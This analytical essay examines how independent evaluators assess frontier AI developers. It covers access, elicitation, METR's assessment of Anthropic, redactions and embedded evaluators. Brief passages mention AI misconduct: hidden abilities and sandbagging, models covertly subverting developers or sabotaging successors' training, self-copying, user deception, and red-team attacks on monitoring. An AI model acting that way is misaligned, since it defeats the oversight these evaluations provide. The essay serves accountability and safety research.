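
Only the developer can provide an unreleased model, and the evaluator has to trust that it is the right one. Developers often keep adjusting a model until shortly before release, so the public may get a different version from the one the evaluator tested, perhaps with stronger safeguards or new abilities. The Frontier Model Forum notes that repeating a developer's tests may require a nearly identical version of the model and the original instructions, scoring rules and settings, which are often difficult to obtain.

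The best version of a model to test depends on the question. Testing whether safeguards work requires the model with its safeguards in place, but testing what the model could do for someone who stole it requires a version without them, because refusals can hide an ability. If the developer offers only the finished product, a dangerous model can look incompetent. Charnock and colleagues add that access to the chain of thought can help distinguish a refusal, or a poor effort, from a real limit.

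A developer can also influence an evaluation without interfering with any individual result, by limiting the time or the number of queries so that the evaluator can't make enough attempts. If a model fails at a task 50 times out of 50, the evaluator can only be 95% confident that its true success rate is below about 6%. After 500 failures out of 500, that upper bound falls to about 0.6%. A success rate of 3% would matter a lot if someone could run a cyberattack thousands of times, and 50 attempts might well miss it.

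Evaluators have complained for years about the limits developers place on their work. Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators still get inconsistent access, limited and often unverifiable information, and days rather than weeks to do their work. The time allowed before release ranges from none to more than 20 working days. Developers reply that longer evaluations tie up their staff and can delay a release. Both problems are real, but a developer that fixes a release date also limits how confident anyone can be about the model by then.

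The Frontier Model Forum says evaluators should receive "only the minimum information necessary", with special care for training data and model weights. But an evaluator often can't explain why it needs a document until it has read it, and the developer can't easily judge the request without knowing what the evaluator suspects. If the developer always decides what is necessary, the evaluator will tend to get only the information needed for the tests the developer had in mind.

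The developers' concern about security has some basis. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models in March and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its public systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a part of its system it had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security. An evaluator that holds secrets from several developers is an attractive target. This is a good reason to let an evaluator read certain documents only on the developer's machines, but a weaker reason to withhold them altogether.

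Developers should also keep a copy of the version that the evaluator tested. Charnock and colleagues argue that lasting access to the same model lets others repeat the tests and makes it harder for a developer to show only its best runs. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

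### Help in bringing out the model's abilities

A model that fails a task can succeed when the evaluator gives it clearer instructions, better software tools or more time to reason. Researchers call getting a model to perform at its best "elicitation", and the developer usually knows more about how to do it than anyone else. In a test for dangerous abilities, the evaluator wants the highest score it can get, because a determined criminal would also keep trying to get the most out of the model.

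Suppose an evaluator finds that a model completes 20% of a set of hacking tasks, and the developer suggests a prompting method that raises this to 35%. The evaluator should accept the help, because it can run the method itself and a successful run proves that the model can do the task. The suggestion also works against the developer if the developer wanted a low score.

Suppose the evaluator finds that the model deceives its user in 12% of conversations. The developer objects that the prompt was confusing. With a clearer prompt, the rate falls to 3%. The first prompt may have been poor, but real users also write confusing prompts, so the evaluator has to judge which situation matters more. It should report both figures and explain its choice.

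Whether a developer wants a high or low score also depends on the test. High scores in programming or mathematics help sell a model, so a developer may be eager to help with those tests. An evaluator that compares several companies' models needs to offer every company the same chance to suggest improvements, or the most attentive developer will appear to have the best model.

A developer's failure to mention a good method is harder to detect than a bad suggestion. The developer might know a much better method than the evaluator is using and not mention it, so the evaluator reports a low score in good faith. The evaluator can ask for the developer's own best results on the same tasks and a written statement that the developer knows of no better method. The evaluator usually can't verify the statement, but a false statement is easier to condemn later than an omission.

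METR's GPT-5 evaluation similarly used an "assurance checklist" of statements from OpenAI about the model. According to Sato, the redactions included some of the checklist's specific language and further details. Readers therefore had to rely on METR's description of OpenAI's assurances. Exact wording matters in such a checklist because, for example, "we know of no better method" is a very different assurance from "we did not test a better method."

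### When the developer holds the test questions

OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark, owned its questions and had most of the answers. Epoch AI, the research group that later worked with METR on MirrorCode, released this set of original and very difficult mathematics problems in November 2024, when the best models could solve fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25%. Epoch revised its paper at about the same time to acknowledge OpenAI's support.

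OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems from Epoch and owned them. It had access to most of the problems and solutions, and had verbally agreed not to train models on them. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Epoch admitted in January 2025 that it should have been more open, and said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3.

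There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke this agreement. But a developer can gain from having the test questions even if it doesn't train on them. It can try several versions of a model on the questions and release the best score, or adjust its methods to suit that kind of problem. Epoch wrote and checked the problems, so the mathematics was sound, but OpenAI's access to them affected what anyone could conclude from a high score.

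Epoch responded by creating a holdout set of about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. If a model scored much higher on the other problems, that would be reason to suspect it had an unfair advantage. But with 50 problems held out, 250 others, and a true score of about 25%, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 13 percentage points. The holdout set could therefore expose a large advantage but would probably miss a small one.

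In April 2025, Epoch tested the public release of o3, which scored about 10%. This does not show that the earlier score was dishonest, because the released model was different, OpenAI may have used more computing power or better tools in December, and the two tests used different sets of problems. But each of these explanations involves a choice OpenAI made about the December test that readers couldn't properly examine.

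Epoch has since disclosed OpenAI's role alongside its results. When it added a harder tier to FrontierMath later in 2025, again with OpenAI's funding, it withheld some of the problems from OpenAI from the start. Disclosure and a holdout set address much of the original concern. The case also suggests that it is safer for an evaluator to take a developer's money to write a test than to give the developer the answers, although the secrecy probably damaged trust more than either.

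### Answers to questions

Evaluators can rarely understand a developer's documents without talking to its staff. The staff who ran an experiment know why they stopped it early and which of its numbers they don't believe. They can also supply an interpretation, which an evaluator may adopt without noticing after a long, helpful conversation with them.

METR's study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic suggests that it helps to interview several employees. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one researcher told METR that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they could now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. If METR had spoken to only one of them, it could have accepted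 a neat explanation that many of their colleagues disputed.

Staff also answered informal polls on the company's Slack by voting with emoji. In October, they estimated on average that Anthropic's best internal model had sped up their own work about twelvefold. METR treated this as very loose evidence. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and a researcher who sets up experiments 12 times faster may still wait just as long for them to run.

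In its May review, METR had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey, partly because earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. The answers are still worth having, but the evaluator has to separate what people observed, such as a two-day job now taking an afternoon, from what they think it means for the company.

The developer can influence interviews by choosing who is available. An evaluator should be able to name the people it wants to meet, speak to them without their managers present, and ask for records that support the most important answers. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing a liaison to coordinate the evaluation. This would save time, but if the liaison also sat in on the interviews, the developer could influence them that way too.

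### Review of the draft

An evaluator that doesn't show the developer its draft will publish avoidable mistakes. It may have misread a graph or used last month's figure for the size of a training run. Correcting these errors is the developer's easiest contribution to defend, because the evaluator can check each correction against the records.

Even true corrections can bias a report. Suppose five errors in a draft make the developer look worse than it should, and five make it look better. If the developer points out only the first five, the corrected report has half as many errors, but all of them favour the developer. The evaluator can reduce this risk by asking the developer to confirm that it has reported errors in both directions, and by checking findings that favour the developer as carefully as those the developer disputes.

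Other comments are harder to classify. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes in response to Anthropic's feedback, most of which affected wording and clarity, but some improved their methodology. If a client spots a weakness in an evaluator's method, the evaluator shouldn't keep the worse method just to prove its independence, but a change of method can alter a conclusion in a way that correcting a date usually can't. The evaluator should tell readers what the old method was and whether the new one gave a different result.

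Brundage and colleagues want companies to have structured opportunities to correct factual errors, with rules to prevent undue influence on the conclusions. Written comments would help, since an evaluator can publish or summarise them. An evaluator can also send the company the factual passages to check before sharing its conclusions. METR (2026) went further by publishing two versions of its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, with an appendix that describes the process and the differences between the versions.

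The Frontier Model Forum favours a closer relationship when an outsider reviews the whole argument for a model's safety. It says these reviews work best with repeated feedback between reviewer and developer and "collaborative exploration of identified issues". This would probably improve the argument, but a reviewer who has helped to repair it over several rounds is no longer well placed to judge whether it is convincing. If the developer can find two reviewers, it could use one to improve the argument and the other to judge the result.

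### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* is the best recent example of how much an evaluator can achieve with deep access, and of what readers can still lose at the final stage. METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the speedup came from AI doing part of the research. This matters because an AI that helps build its successor could leave people less time to notice a new danger.

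According to Brinsa, Anthropic had already said in its public August report that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR could also read a less definite private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was consistent with the estimate, but it made the answer sound more certain and reassuring than it was.

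From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models and internal data on training, and let it speak to researchers who could explain them. Bot Mutiny reports that METR also saw figures on staff numbers and AI use. METR also learned when each model became available to most Anthropic employees, which was useful because public release dates don't show how long a model has already been helping with research. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

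Most of the METR staff who worked on the study concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Well-specified tasks have clear instructions and results that someone can grade. It is less clear how far the gains extend to open-ended work, such as deciding which experiment to try next.

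Part of the evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. METR estimated that these scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers gave an estimate of 1.4. This may be because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than its rivals do.

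METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the acceleration. It thought causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. METR called this judgment substantially uncertain.

The estimates therefore depend heavily on judgment, and readers can examine only part of the evidence METR used. Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR disclosed that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details "could accelerate other AI developers".

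METR reported this reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged on X that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

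Under the distinction between evidence and judgment, Anthropic did well during the study but less well at the end. METR had sole control over its methods and conclusions, and it criticised the company's public wording. But Anthropic then decided what everyone else could use as evidence, so an insurer reading the report gets METR's opinion and only a partial explanation of it.

This loss is larger because the evidence was ambiguous. METR writes that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to combine them. Readers could have trusted a competent evaluator to read clear evidence correctly, but it is much more useful to have several experts look at evidence on which they could reasonably disagree.

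### Redaction and publication

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. A company that has found a way to speed up AI research should probably not publish it, especially if it believes, as Anthropic's chief executive argued in September, that the industry should slow down. But the same redactions protect the company's commercial lead. They could in principle also hide something embarrassing, and outsiders cannot tell these motives apart.

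METR reduced the problem by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also says it described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, although some were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. Such a list prevents a developer from quietly removing unfavourable evidence so that the rest looks complete, but readers still can't judge how strong the missing evidence was.

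A second outsider could check whether the redactions match the stated reason. METR was in a position to do this when it wrote its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), because Anthropic shared its draft with and without redactions. In the later review of the February report on automated research, METR did not assess whether leaving out the non-public evidence was appropriate. When METR writes the redacted report, someone else has to check the redactions. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full version to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. A regulator would be the most useful of these readers, since the board and executives work for the company.

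Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much evidence as they can, so that other scientists can form their own views and notice if an evaluator is too friendly. She accepts that some redactions are unavoidable. METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, for instance, explained its methods in an appendix but did not include its prompts or code. Cotra also favors openness because AI companies learn about each other's safety practices mainly from what they publish. But Anthropic redacts details because other companies would learn from them.

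These positions conflict less when the evidence concerns safeguards, because it is usually good if a rival copies a better way to train a model to behave. They conflict badly in a study of research speed, because rivals may also learn from the best evidence of acceleration how to achieve it. One compromise would be to give redactions an expiry date. A technique that gives Anthropic an advantage in October 2026 may be common knowledge a year later, and METR could then publish the evidence so others could check its conclusion.

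The publication date also matters. In November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. By then the finding was mainly useful for judging Anthropic's honesty and methods, because any harm from using those models inside the company could already have happened. An evaluator can't avoid all delay, but a contract can limit the developer's time to review a draft and let the evaluator publish when that time runs out.

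Most people will see a published report in a much shorter form. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised METR's finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. That summary is fair, but it omits that the finding was restricted to well-specified tasks and that the true figure may have been 1.3. A specialist correcting it could explain METR's uncertainty, but would have to leave out most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

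## Evaluators who work inside the developer

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, with access close to that of senior staff. They can see far more than a visiting evaluator and can easily ask staff to explain what they see, but they also work every day among the people whose work they are judging.

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. Nobody would trust such a promise unless it could be checked, so he proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access". The outsiders would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training and the finished models. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), a hostile reply, quotes the passage. Amodei committed Anthropic to providing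 this access whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI that day, and Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also called for embedded evaluators.

The best argument for embedding evaluators is timing. Outside evaluators have mostly tested a nearly final model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and a misaligned model could use that time to run copies of itself without permission or to sabotage the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where staff use the model, and an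 evaluator cannot learn that by testing the model. Apollo Research was hoping to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote this, but I think the argument is right.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have arranged

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR this kind of access. EconoTimes reported that six METR employees now have company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the six can use internal systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team, and that the company cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic could veto the review that Jurkovic and colleagues published five days after the announcement, because those reviewers had started under older terms.

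Anthropic can still require some redactions. Amodei said these would cover security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, and that the company could not remove a finding just because it was unfavorable. Chiodo told Krywko that a developer that reserves a right to redact in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That is too strict, since METR should not publish instructions for stealing a model. But "proprietary" is broad enough that it could cover most of what an embedded evaluator learns.

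Anthropic wrote that it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as the company does. This goal is more ambitious than letting an outsider check a report. The company is also working with SecureBio and Accenture.

OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms.

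| Developer and evaluator | What the evaluator examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices | Six people in its offices; METR publishes its results |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second study, of monitoring, has only preliminary agreement |
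| OpenAI and Goodfire | The model's internal workings during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience; Goodfire will also publish some findings |

Mowshowitz approves of the four choices and is glad that OpenAI did this voluntarily, but he argues that it falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI gives its assessors "some of the same internal resources" as its researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs. An employee who notices something odd in one system can look in another, while an assessor whose access covers one training run has to ask the developer, which decides whether the question is in scope.

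These are still substantial projects. If Apollo Research's six people work full-time, they will put in two person-years, nearly four times what METR committed to its autumn study of Anthropic. METR can design its own searches within the chosen training run and follow up on what it finds, so OpenAI has limited where METR looks but has less influence over how it searches.

### Claims an outsider can refute

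Apollo Research will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developer, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The assessment follows Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which builds an evaluation around verifying or falsifying the developer's safety claims.

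Cotra had objected in September that developers' claims were too vague for anyone to verify. She wanted outside investigators to form their own hypotheses and produce new evidence, as scientists do. The four claims partly answer her objection, because a single clear case of attempted subversion during internal use would refute the third one.

Confirming the claims is much harder. If Apollo Research examined 1,000 randomly chosen sessions of internal use and found no attempt at subversion, it could be 95% confident that attempts occurred in fewer than about 0.3% of sessions. If OpenAI's staff had run a million sessions, there could still have been attempts in up to about 3,000 of them. A good report would give this bound as well as the finding that the sample contained no attempts.

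The agreement also limits what Apollo Research can publish from conversations with staff. Apollo Research may use an employee's statement only if it can verify the statement independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo Research can disclose the refusal and explain how this limits the conclusions.

This rule has a sensible purpose, since employees can be wrong about their own company and a formal statement gives readers someone to hold responsible if it is false. But embedding is valuable partly because staff will say things in private that their employer would not put in writing. If an engineer says that a monitor was switched off for a week and the logs confirm it, Apollo Research can publish the finding. If nobody kept the logs, OpenAI decides whether the public hears about it. If it refuses, readers learn at most that the company declined to attest to something.

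### Five conditions for embedding

Six days after Amodei's essay, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter to all frontier developers. They include the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio, who signed in a personal capacity. The letter is therefore partly evaluators setting out the terms on which they would like to work. Its five conditions match fairly well the threats to independence that accountants recognise.

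| Condition | What the signatories want | Threat it mainly answers |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Editorial control; no ownership by a developer, no other significant business with it, no pay that depends on the findings | Self-interest |
| Several evaluators | Different organisations and kinds of expertise, free to report where they disagree | Familiarity |
| Transparency | Public methods, findings and terms; a direct line to the board; redactions only for certain reasons and within a time limit | None directly, but it makes advocacy and familiarity easier to detect |
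| Protection from retaliation | Protection against retaliatory lawsuits; funding that will survive an unflattering report | Intimidation |
| Access like that of senior staff | The systems, data, tools and spaces that comparable employees use; private conversations with staff | Intimidation, because the developer has less help to withhold |

The first condition is hard for commercial evaluators to meet. Accenture would have to show that it has no other significant business with Anthropic, which may be difficult for a consultancy whose clients want help with AI. Apollo Research promotes a monitoring product called Watcher, so readers of its reports will want to know whether OpenAI is a customer. Goodfire is a harder case. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and was turned down.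 The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but the signatories' condition covers only present ownership, and the hope of a future sale could influence an evaluator more than any fee.

Several evaluators help most when they examine the same thing. Suppose, with invented numbers, one evaluator has a 40% chance of missing or softening a particular problem. If a second has the same chance and works independently, the chance that both do so is 16% (0.4 × 0.4). The benefit shrinks if both rely on the same helpful employee for their explanation, and disappears if they have different assignments. OpenAI's agreements mostly give each evaluator its own subject, so four evaluators can cover more ground than one without checking each other's work.

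The signatories would allow redactions only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to redact any confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo Research can then tell readers how the missing evidence affects their ability to judge the conclusion.

Money gives evaluators some protection from retaliation. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so no developer can threaten its survival by cancelling a contract. A developer can still retaliate by giving the next place inside the company to someone else. The signatories want evaluators protected from retaliation in general, but the measures they specify concern lawsuits and funding, and neither would ensure that an evaluator is invited back.

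The fifth condition removes one way for the developer to apply pressure, because an evaluator with its own login does not need to stay on good terms with a manager to get a document. But it makes another threat worse, because six people who share an office with the staff for months will make friends there. "They go to staff drinks nights on Friday night and they enjoy it," Chiodo told Krywko, and he thinks this makes the company difficult to criticise. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

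The signatories want evaluators to disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest, which could include friendships, but they set no limit on how long an evaluator may work inside the developer and no waiting period before the evaluator can take a job there. They acknowledge that their list is incomplete, and I would add both.

They also don't mention self-review, which becomes more likely the longer an evaluator stays. A METR employee spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents, and another did the same at OpenAI later that year with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. Finding a flaw does not compromise an evaluator, but the developer's staff working alongside them will naturally ask how to fix it. If METR designed the repair and then assessed the monitoring again, it would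 be judging its own work.

### Whether access amounts to oversight

In October, Evelyn Aswad, a law professor at the University of Oklahoma, asked whether Anthropic's plan will create meaningful oversight (Aswad, 2026, *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*). Oversight usually means that the company has to respond to what an inspector finds, and giving the inspector access does not by itself require it to.

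Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The evidence of closeness is METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest.

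One reply is that METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic. It publicly rejected the support Anthropic had offered for a conclusion in Anthropic's February risk report, and later criticised the wording of the August one. Gyges goes too far in suggesting that the plan looks like an attempt to evade oversight, because a company with that aim could have found a more agreeable partner. But the first criticism dates from May, before METR's staff moved into Anthropic's offices, and the second appeared only three weeks after Anthropic announced the move. METR's record is therefore only moderate evidence of how the same people will behave after a year in those offices.

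Cotra argues for publishing the evidence, and this reply depends less on trusting METR because other scientists could judge the evaluators for themselves. Those scientists also have different incentives from company employees, since they would suffer from a catastrophe but have much less to gain from faster progress. The reply fails when the developer redacts the key evidence, as Anthropic did in METR's autumn assessment.

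The objection about authority is the hardest to answer. Apollo Research concedes that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on decisions about frontier development. An evaluator can warn the public, and under the signatories' terms it could also go straight to the board, but it cannot delay a release. A developer could give its evaluators some power to delay a release by promising to wait until the board has answered their findings in writing, though it could break that promise.

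METR's social ties have no quick remedy, because the people best able to find a flaw in a frontier model often trained alongside the people who built it. A team from a large consultancy would probably have fewer friends at Anthropic but also know less about its models. This is a good reason to have both kinds of evaluator examine the same question, even though it costs more.

### The comparison with bank examiners

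Amodei cited a precedent from banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. In the United States, examiners from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency work full-time at the largest banks. Their working day resembles an embedded evaluator's, but their legal position is very different.

| | Resident bank examiner | Embedded AI evaluator |
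|---|---|---|
| Why they are there | The law requires supervision | The developer invited them |
| Access to records | A legal right | Whatever the agreement allows |
| If the company refuses | The regulator can compel it | The evaluator can disclose the refusal, if the agreement permits |
| If they find a serious problem | The regulator can order changes and impose fines | The evaluator can publish, subject to redactions |
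| Who reads the findings | Mainly the bank and its regulators, in confidence | The public |
| Who can end the arrangement | The regulator | Either side |

Supervisors can become too close to the firms they oversee even when they have legal powers over them. In 2009, after the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had the finance professor David Beim review its supervision of banks. He concluded that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks, and one person he interviewed reported seeing this capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. The review was internal and based on interviews, so it cannot establish how much harm the deference did. Those supervisors worked for a public body, and the banks could not dismiss them. An evaluator who depends on the developer's continued invitation has more reason to be deferential.

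Legal access does not remove the need for cooperation. A bank examiner can demand every trading record but still needs someone to explain which of the thousands of positions worry the traders. An evaluator reading a developer's training logs needs the same kind of help. If no explanation comes, the examiner can insist on one, while the evaluator has to decide whether it is worth a dispute with the developer.

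Rotating evaluators is the usual remedy for familiarity, but it loses what they have learned about the developer. The factory audits that Short and colleagues analysed suggest a modest benefit, since teams with a returning member reported slightly fewer violations. However, accounting firms needed fewer hours once they knew a client, and an AI developer's systems are probably harder to learn than most companies' accounts. There are also too few AI evaluators to replace whole organisations often.

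Rotating people would be easier. If METR replaced two of its six people at Anthropic every four months, each would stay for a year, and four of the six would always have at least four months' experience. Newcomers would also be more likely to ask why everyone had stopped worrying about something. American law makes senior bank examiners wait a year before they work for a bank they have examined, and a contract between a developer and an evaluator could include the same rule.

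Outsiders can check an embedded evaluator's work more easily than a bank examiner's, because the evaluator's reports are public and readers can compare them from year to year and with those of other evaluators. Bank examiners' reports are confidential, so outsiders can rarely tell whether a particular examiner has become too friendly with a bank. But publication does not replace the examiner's right to stay at a bank that resents a harsh examination. A developer that resents a harsh report can let the evaluator's agreement run out, and unless the contract makes it give a reason, outsiders may never know why the evaluator left.
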